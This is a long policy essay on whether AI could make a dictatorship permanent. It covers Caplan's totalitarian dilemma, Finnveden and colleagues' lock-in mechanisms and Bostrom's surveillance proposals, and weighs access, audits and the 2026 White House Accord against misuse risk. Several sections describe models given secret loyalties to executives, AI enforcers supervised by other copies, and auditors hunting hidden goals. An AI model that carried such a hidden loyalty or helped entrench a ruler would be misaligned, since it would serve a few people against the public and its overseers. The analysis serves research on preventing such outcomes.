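The economist Bryan Caplan examines that assumption in "The totalitarian threat", a chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Totalitarian governments, which try to remake how people think and behave, killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century. Hitler's government lasted less than 13 years, and the Soviet Union and China became much less brutal after Stalin and Mao died. Caplan asks whether such regimes were bound to be short-lived or the world was lucky.

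Caplan thinks it was mostly luck that past totalitarian regimes ended. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home and fell only because he lost a war that he had chosen to fight. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their power was very secure even while millions of their people starved. In his view, totalitarianism ended because new leaders were no longer willing to sacrifice lives and wealth to maintain it. The Soviet leadership could have chosen a hardliner in 1985 but chose Mikhail Gorbachev, whose reforms got out of control.

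New leaders lost faith largely because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime could keep its future leaders from learning this by closing its borders, as North Korea and communist Albania did. But a closed country can't borrow ideas, so it falls behind and may eventually become easy to conquer. Caplan calls this the totalitarian dilemma. He says a totalitarian world government would escape it, because there would be no freer country for its leaders to compare it with and no rival to conquer it if it stagnated. A world divided among a few totalitarian states, as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, would be nearly as stable.

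Caplan therefore doubts that better surveillance would make such regimes last longer. They already controlled the public, and after Stalin the Soviet Union did so by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. The real threat was secret doubters inside the ruling party. He worries more about brain scans or genetic tests that could expose these doubters, and about medicine that would keep a dictator alive.

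He estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within 1,000 years and last at least another 1,000. His estimate drops to 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and rises to 25% if it falls to one. He admits these figures are guesses, but they show how much his fear depends on the loss of outside rivals.

### How AI could make lock-in possible

Caplan says little about AI in his chapter, and for some years nobody defended in detail the claim that AI could freeze a society in place. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, a 2021 post on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky called the claim a weak point of his own case for AI's importance and described his treatment of it as "pretty hand-wavy". Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) gave a detailed argument for it in *AGI and Lock-in*. They assume AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply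 as a person, and argue that such AI would make lock-in feasible for a wide range of goals and that the resulting institutions could last for millions of years.

People pass on their values imperfectly, and even a written constitution leaves later readers to guess what its writers would have thought about new problems. An AI system could learn a ruler's goals in great detail, and people could store the whole system and consult it later. The stored system needn't decay, because a computer can compare several copies and restore whichever value most of them hold. If each copy of a digit has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted between checks, the chance of a wrong result is about 0.03% with three copies and about one in 80 million with nine. Keeping copies on several continents protects them against fires and earthquakes.

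A regime could next replace the people who carry out its orders with AI systems. Soldiers and officials age, retire and change their minds, as Gorbachev's generation did. AI systems wouldn't die, and if their developers had succeeded in giving them the goals the regime intended, they would have no reason to defect. Developers can't yet do this reliably, but Finnveden and colleagues think it would be easier for a dominant regime, because it would need only human-level systems, could spend years testing them, and could ban competing AI.

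AI systems might still change as they learned, so the regime would have to check them. It could reset them frequently to an earlier state and have other systems supervise them. When a new kind of decision came up, it could start several fresh copies of the original system, explain the situation to each in a different way, and compare their answers. If an idea repeatedly changed the systems' judgments, the regime could forbid it. At the extreme, it could stop all philosophy and technological progress.

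In the last step, the regime has no rival strong enough to remove it. Finnveden and colleagues imagine an institution with unchallenged military and economic power, perhaps because most of the world's powers agreed to create it. Since machines would do all its essential work, a strike couldn't bring it down. It would only have to stop people from building dangerous weapons or escaping into space.

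If necessary, a regime could assign an AI to watch each person. Researchers estimated in 2022 that renting enough computing for one human-level watcher cost about $10 an hour. For everyone on Earth, that comes to about $700 trillion a year, roughly six times world GDP. If computing became 100 times cheaper, the cost would fall to about 6% of world GDP. They think much less surveillance would probably be enough.

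Finnveden and colleagues are confident about storage and about a dominant institution's ability to defend itself, but less confident that AI systems' goals can be kept fixed. They argue only that lock-in is possible, not that anyone is likely to choose it. The same methods could preserve something good, such as free elections or a ban on a terrible weapon.

### What a small yearly risk adds up to

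If a regime has the same chance *p* of falling every year, then for its median life to be *n* years, *p* must satisfy (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.5.

| Yearly chance of falling | Median life | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 34 years | one in 600 million |
| 0.1% | 690 years | 37% |
| 0.01% | 6,900 years | 90% |
| 0.0001% | 690,000 years | 99.9% |

To get from the first row to the third, a regime has to remove nearly every threat. Suppose the 2% yearly risk consists of a 0.8% chance of defeat by foreigners, a 0.6% chance of a coup or revolt, and a 0.6% chance that a new leader dismantles the system. If AI enforcers ended all coups and revolts and a world government ended all foreign wars, the risk from new leaders would still limit the regime's median life to about 115 years.

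The yearly risk may not stay constant, though. Under Lindy's Law (Roman, 2023), the longer something has lasted, the longer it is likely to continue. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a regime could first make itself safe for a few decades, then use that time to become safer. If its yearly risk started at 2% and halved every 20 years, it would have about a 55% chance of never falling. Its security wouldn't have to be nearly perfect at the start, but it would have to keep finding and removing new threats.

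### Succession and drift

Ageing may matter less than Caplan thinks. In an analysis cited by Finnveden and colleagues, Anders Sandberg estimates that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Caplan and Sandberg could both be right, because most dictators lose power before old age can remove them, while the few as secure as Stalin or Mao rule until they die. Longer lives would therefore mainly help the worst dictators. Repression can also outlast a dictator, as in North Korea, where power has passed from father to son twice without the country becoming freer.

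AI enforcers don't solve the succession problem if they obey a person. When the ruler dies, they will obey whoever inherits the right to command them, and that heir might loosen control as Gorbachev did. To prevent this, the ruler would have to make them serve a fixed goal that no heir could change. He would then be unable to change it himself, unless he kept an exception that a rival might exploit. Finnveden and colleagues accept that almost nobody may want to give up that freedom. A ruler who wants power rather than a particular kind of society has little reason to give it up.

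Even a perfectly copied goal would also need interpreting. A system told to preserve respect for a religion would have to decide what counted as respect in a society its makers never imagined. Fresh copies could vote on the answer, but voting removes only random mistakes, and every copy would share any flaw in the original system. Finnveden and colleagues' main worry about defence is similarly that a cyberattack might do worldwide damage to a highly centralised society, when it would do only local damage to a divided one.

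A regime could avoid many of these problems by preventing change, so the argument is most convincing for a world that stagnates. But a regime can safely stagnate only if it has no rivals.

### Rivals and the historical record

Getting rid of rivals may be the hardest part of making domination last. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* points out that a regime would first have to dominate much of the world, and then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance and social change. Nuclear-armed states would resist, and their hidden forces may survive for a long time. When Bostrom suggested that a breakthrough in AI might let one country subdue the others, Caplan replied that modern communications would make it very hard to keep the breakthrough secret for long enough. The short lag between the best models and their imitators supports Caplan's view, though a rival that copied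 a model would still need the chips to run it at scale.

A regime that ruled only one country could still last longer than past ones. Closed countries used to fall behind because they couldn't learn from outsiders. If AI systems did its research, a closed country might keep up without letting its future leaders travel or study abroad. Caplan's dilemma would then be weaker, even without a world government. A reader commenting on his summary of the chapter at Econlib (2005) raised an opposite difficulty, that a world dictator would have no foreign enemy to justify extraordinary powers. That would matter less to a ruler whose enforcers were machines, because he wouldn't have to justify anything to them.

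Past rulers have often expected their work to last. The Egyptian pharaoh Akhenaten suppressed the worship of all gods but one and gave his monuments names meaning that they would stand forever. After he died, the old religion gradually returned and people demolished many of his monuments. The Nazis' "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years. These regimes depended on mortal followers and had foreign enemies, so their failure is weak evidence about a regime with neither. But their leaders' confidence did not predict how long they would last, and the confidence of a future regime's leaders might not either.

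A few decades of stability would also be weak evidence that a regime could last for millennia. North Korea has lasted 78 years, but a state with a 2% yearly chance of falling would have about a 21% chance of lasting that long. If people knew only how long a regime had survived, they would have to wait about 30,000 years to be 95% confident that its yearly risk was below 0.01%. Claims that a regime could last for thousands of years therefore have to rest on reasoning about how it would work, and Finnveden and colleagues admit that they can't rule out every source of drift. The case that AI could make a dictatorship last for several lifetimes is much stronger, because AI would only have to greatly reduce the familiar threats to the regime.

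### How much should a lasting harm count?

Some philosophers think how long a harm lasts matters more than almost anything else about it. Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. Most people see the biggest difference between peace and the first war, but Parfit thought the two wars differed much more, because only the second would prevent all the generations that might have followed. Bostrom's definition of existential risk in *Existential Risks* reflects a similar idea. If people could otherwise live on Earth for another million years, a collapse that took 5,000 years to repair would affect 0.5% of that time, while extinction or a permanent tyranny would affect nearly all of it.

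If every year of oppression counts equally, even an unlikely lock-in can account for most of the expected harm. Suppose a new dictatorship has a 95% chance of being an ordinary one, with a 2% risk of falling each year, and a 5% chance of being one with a yearly risk of only 0.01%. On average it would last about 550 years, and more than 90% of that average would come from the unlikely case. Someone who holds this view would then care mostly about preventing the longer-lasting kind.

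Other philosophers object that people who never exist can't be harmed by their absence. They can agree that extinction would be terrible for everyone who died but deny that the loss of future generations makes it vastly worse. This objection applies much less to a lasting tyranny, because its future victims would exist and suffer. Caplan suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction.

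Economists often give future harms and benefits less weight the further away they are. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a tyranny that lasted forever would count as only about 100 times as bad as a single year of it, and one that lasted 500 years would count as almost as bad. Many philosophers reject this discounting for human suffering because later pain is just as real. They accept a discount for the chance that the harm won't happen, but the yearly chance that the regime falls already accounts for much of that.

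A more practical objection is that nobody can foresee what an action today will do in 1,000 years. If a tiny change in a guessed probability can outweigh any number of people alive now, whoever makes the guess can justify almost anything, including harsh measures against people today. This is a good reason not to base policy only on the longest imaginable futures, but a much weaker reason to ignore a dictatorship that might last a century, since many of the people who would live under it have already been born.

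## Do the remedies for one danger worsen the other?

A government that wants to prevent mass destruction can limit who has dangerous tools, or watch the people who have them. Both give power to whoever sets the limits or does the watching, and that power could help somebody build a lasting dictatorship. Spreading AI widely makes a dictatorship harder to establish, but some of the people who receive it may want to use it to kill. This dilemma affects most proposals for governing AI, some much more than others.

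### Bostrom's case for surveillance

Bostrom looked for a remedy that would work against almost any black ball, and found the milder ones inadequate. Scientists can keep a discovery secret, but others will make it again. Governments can restrict materials, but not ones as common as glass and batteries. Punishment doesn't deter people who are willing to die. Bostrom guesses that even halving the number of people who want mass destruction would cut the risk from small groups by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how destructive the technology would be. If one attacker could kill everyone, it would hardly matter whether there were 8,000 potential attackers or 4,000.

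That leaves preventive policing, which means watching everyone closely enough to stop an attack during its preparation. In the most intensive version Bostrom describes, the "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a "freedom tag" fitted with cameras and microphones round their neck. AI examines the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. Bostrom calculates that if the system cost about $140 per person per year, it would take less than 1% of world GDP, and it might pay for itself by reducing ordinary crime.

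The $140 is Bostrom's assumption, and it comes to 1.6 cents an hour. In 2022, Finnveden and colleagues put the cost of a human-level AI watcher at about $10 an hour. A simpler program could do most of the watching, but it would probably make more mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one person in 1,000 each day, officers would face eight million false alarms a day.

Policing within countries wouldn't be enough. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, any country that refused to watch its citizens would endanger everybody else. Surveillance at home also wouldn't stop governments from attacking each other. Bostrom therefore adds global governance strong enough to make states cooperate even where their vital security interests conflict. A world institution could provide that governance, and in theory so could a single superpower able to impose its will on all other states.

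Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance could protect a despot from rebellion, or help an intolerant majority find anyone who lives differently. He also warns that a world government would be a single point of failure, because whoever captured it might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better way. Caplan feared this outcome most. Bostrom does not say whether the protection would be worth the risk.

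The choice is harder because such a system would take many years to build, but a dangerous discovery might leave only days to act. Bostrom considers building it in advance and leaving most of it unused, which he admits would create the means for "turnkey totalitarianism". One partial safeguard is "structured transparency", under which several independent bodies must agree before anyone can use the system, and officials see only the information they need. He also argues that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a panic. He expects that after attackers had ruined a few great cities, the public would support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If one person in a million were a plotter, that policy would imprison 800,000 innocent people worldwide.

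### How many people should have access

Forethought argues that the risk of a coup is very high if only one person or organisation can use a dangerous capability, but that if everybody can use it, so can terrorists and hostile states. It recommends sharing such capabilities with several trusted groups, including auditors, government safety institutes and members of both the executive and the legislature, and having several of these groups monitor how the capabilities are used. Denying everyone access would be safe only if nobody could get round the ban, because a single person who did would have sole use of the capability.

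An example with invented numbers shows why a middle course might work. Suppose each group with access has a 1% chance per year of leaking the capability to someone who wants to kill, and a 30% chance of going along with an attempted coup, but any one group can stop the coup by refusing.

| Groups with access | Yearly chance of at least one leak | Chance that all go along with a coup |
|---|---|---|
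| 1 | 1% | 30% |
| 3 | 3% | 2.7% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.0006% |
| 200 | 87% | practically zero |

A single bad or careless group is enough to cause a leak, but a coup requires all of them. Adding the first few groups therefore greatly reduces the risk of a coup while only slightly increasing the risk of leaks. Adding a hundred more makes leaks more likely and provides almost no further protection against a coup.

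The result depends on the groups deciding independently. If a president appoints the heads of all ten, they may offer little more protection than one group. The groups also need some power, since an auditor who discovers a plot but can't interrupt it or tell anyone is not much of an obstacle. Bostrom's structured transparency has the same weakness.

Four policies would change who has access, and each affects the two dangers differently.

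| Policy | Effect on mass destruction | Effect on concentration of power |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted access | Gives defenders a head start | Strengthens whoever chooses the users |
| Open-weight release | Helps attackers as well as defenders | Prevents a monopoly on models, but not on computing power |
| A single state-led project | Makes theft and leaks less likely | Greatly strengthens whoever runs it |
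| Export controls on chips | May delay the spread of dangerous models | Widens the leading country's advantage |

### Vetted access in 2026

Under vetted access, a company or government decides who may use a capability. Anthropic's Project Glasswing began this way. The organisations Anthropic added in June came from more than 15 countries and included power, water and healthcare providers, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. Vetting gives hospitals some protection without giving the model to everyone.

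The same month, the American government began to take over decisions about who could use new models. Anthropic took two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline to comply with a directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. Two weeks later, the government let a small group of defenders use Mythos 5 again, but Fable 5, which Anthropic had presented as the safer of the two, stayed offline. On the same day, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to customers whom the administration had approved, about 20 at first. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't want this arrangement to become "the long-term default". Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, criticized it as having no law, process or oversight behind it.

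In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the Trump administration was dictating who could use the latest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official denied that the administration approves companies' releases. In August, the administration finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but it had not published the framework by September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The large companies had seen it, but most open-source developers had not (Stan, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, 2026).

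One leaked detail matters for the risk of a coup. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), citing Axios, reports that several officials can use a new model during its 30-day review, while the company's own employees face limits on using it. Forethought, by contrast, recommends that employees and auditors have the same access as executives and the head of state. The review is short and the models of 2026 can't run a coup, but a much stronger model under the same rules would give a few officials a capability that hardly anyone else could examine. The 30 days also give defenders little time, since the median organisation takes 87 days to patch a flaw that attackers are already using.

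Other countries depend on Washington's choices too. In September there were reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British government testers until an American review was complete. In October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the testers were evaluating the latest models. According to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, he added that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

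A law could instead set public criteria for vetting, let rejected applicants appeal, and give the decision to a body that the president doesn't control. This would probably make vetting slower, which matters because open-weight models may have the same ability within months.

### Open weights, a national project and chip controls

Publishing a model's weights makes it much harder for a company or government to keep the model's abilities to itself, but attackers gain more from this than a would-be dictator's opponents do. An attacker may need only one copy of a good enough model, while a citizen with one copy is no match for a government running a million. Forethought similarly argues that a few people can still have exclusive capabilities when everyone has the model, if getting the best results takes more computing power than others can afford.

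Open release still helps guard against domination, because researchers can learn from a public model what their rulers could do with a similar one. A developer could keep much of this benefit and reduce the danger by letting defenders use a model for several months before publishing it. According to The Blaze, the American review framework exempts open models, so it imposes no such delay. Its restrictions on closed models can therefore protect the public only until open models catch up.

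Forethought accepts that a single state-led project could end the race between companies, put more money into safety and make models harder to steal. But nobody outside the project would know enough to check its models for secret loyalties, and there would be no equally capable rival system to monitor them. The project would also have less reason to share its best models, because it wouldn't have to compete for customers. The government and army would depend on one supplier, so a hidden flaw or loyalty could affect all their systems at once.

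Forethought would avoid centralisation unless it were necessary to reduce other risks. If a country did centralise, Forethought would want legislators, courts and preferably allied countries to oversee the project, several companies to sell access to its models, and no official to be able to decide too much alone. An American project would not by itself restrict open-weight models from China, so it might cause most of the concentration of power without stopping those models from spreading.

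Export controls on chips mostly target rival states. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. A terrorist who downloads a finished model doesn't need a data centre, so the controls affect small groups only by slowing the companies that publish such models. If tighter controls made Chinese models lag by nine months instead of six, as Tom's Hardware thought possible, defenders would have three more months to prepare. The leading models' advantage in the length of tasks they could handle would also nearly double, based on METR's latest estimate of the pace of progress.

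People judge that larger lead according to whom they fear. Amodei puts the Chinese Communist Party first among dangerous actors, and from that point of view, leaving it with less computing power protects people from domination. But the same policy leaves American leaders with fewer rivals able to resist them, which would trouble someone more worried about a coup in Washington. The controls are also a weak defence against repression within China, because the facial recognition that helped Chinese police was much older and narrower than a frontier model.

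### Binding the people in charge

Most of the safeguards Forethought proposes restrict people who already control AI, so they need not help terrorists. One rule would prevent any single person from commanding enough military AI to stage a coup. For example, junior officers could each control a small group of machines, so that a general would still need their cooperation, or any order to a large group could require several people's approval. A more speculative rule would bar autonomous weapons from firing on their own country's citizens, leaving human soldiers to deal with any uprising.

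Auditors would look for secret loyalties by examining a model's internal workings, its training data, its training code and that code's change history. Developers could also store a digital fingerprint of each finished model in several places, so that others could detect any changes to it. Security would have to stop even the chief executive from getting a version without safeguards. These measures would also help against misaligned AI, since an auditor searching for a loyalty to the chief executive might find a goal that nobody intended.

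Some safeguards against one danger do increase the other. Auditors need deep access, and each one is another person a spy could bribe. Forethought also wants autonomous weapons to have a remote off switch that people control. The switch could stop a coup, but an enemy who got hold of it could disable an army during a war.

Buying military AI from several suppliers protects against one company's hidden loyalties if the suppliers don't all rely on the same AI project. But it also lets a government more easily replace a company that refuses an order, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed. Protecting against both dangers would require every supplier to accept the same limits, which Forethought wants governments to write into contracts and laws.

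A leader determined to take power could remove many of these protections. Forethought replies that some would-be usurpers would try only if they saw an easy opening, and that even powerful people should want strong rules while nobody knows who will be in a position to seize power. The second argument is weakest for a president or chief executive who already expects to be in that position, which is a good reason to adopt the rules early.

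### Defences that watch nobody

Air filters, stocks of masks, spare transformers for the power grid and factories that can switch quickly to a new vaccine all limit the damage from an attack without giving officials a list of names or a new way to punish anyone. Air filters also remove germs whether they came from a terrorist, a careless laboratory or a bat. DNA screening collects some information about customers, but far less than a freedom tag would.

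Such defences may also reduce the risk of domination, because the public would be most likely to demand surveillance after a devastating attack. People who had lived through a small, contained outbreak would have less reason to accept mass surveillance than people who had lost a tenth of their city. But vaccination and quarantine can also give governments emergency powers, so defences that work without anyone's orders carry the least risk of domination.

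Bostrom also favours speeding up protective technologies, such as better outbreak detection, but he doesn't think they can solve the whole problem. For some weapons, defence may always be harder than attack. No filter or vaccine would protect a city in the easy-nukes story. The case for relying on physical defences is therefore strong for pandemics, the best-studied route to mass death by a small group, but much weaker for a weapon nobody has yet imagined.

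### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep it from hacking or entering computer systems in unintended ways.
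2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the controls, hears from the teams and auditors, and ensures that problems are fixed.

The Accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord doesn't set up a common auditor or specify a single testing method.

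The companies agreed on deadlines at a White House meeting on 3 December. By 31 December 2026 they are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce how they will introduce the technical controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards, and they "will aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The White House statement again names cybersecurity and biosecurity as critical areas, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026).

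These promises mostly address mass destruction and AI systems that act against their developers' wishes. They do little about people who use obedient AI to take power. The accord, reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, calls for technology that "behaves as intended", but a model secretly loyal to a chief executive would behave as he intended. None of the four layers limits what a president may do with AI. The board committee could restrain a chief executive, but less so if he controls enough votes to replace the directors.

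An auditor could go further than the Accord requires and look for secret loyalties, if the company allowed it. OpenAI's recent programme for outside assessors suggests that access may be limited. In November, OpenAI admitted staff from four research organisations. According to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx said only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Forethought's audits would require much more access.

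The Accord might also concentrate power slightly, because the six companies will meet regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that this could raise antitrust concerns and says plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which would turn many of the Accord's principles into law and could apply them to companies that never signed.

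### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Several of these disputes are about facts. Larger laboratory trials could show whether AI lets novices make pathogens, which would help researchers judge how much open release endangers people. Researchers could also plant secret loyalties in test models and count how many the auditors find. If auditors missed most of them, that would suggest that a single national project is much more dangerous than it seemed, and that it is much more important to have several independent developers.

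Other disputes would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. Suppose a surveillance programme halved the yearly risk of a deliberate epidemic but doubled the yearly risk of an AI-enabled coup. Righetti's central estimates, assuming capable AI and no safeguards, are a 1.05% yearly chance of an epidemic and 2.5 million deaths if one happens, so the programme would save about 13,000 lives a year on average. The Cognitive Revolution's figure for a coup works out at about 0.35% a year, so the programme would add 0.35 percentage points to that risk. On those numbers, the programme would be worth having only to someone who thought a coup less bad than about 3.75 million deaths.

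That threshold depends heavily on the chance of an epidemic. It is about 540,000 deaths at the low end of Righetti's range for that chance and about 46 million at the high end. But people can't run a trial to find out where a coup belongs on that scale. Most coups have killed far fewer than half a million people, while the totalitarian governments of the twentieth century killed more than 100 million. Someone who expects AI to make a dictatorship last for generations will place a coup much higher on the scale than someone who expects the dictatorship to fall within a decade. People also disagree about whether a government may take away everyone's privacy, which is a certain loss, to prevent deaths that might never happen.
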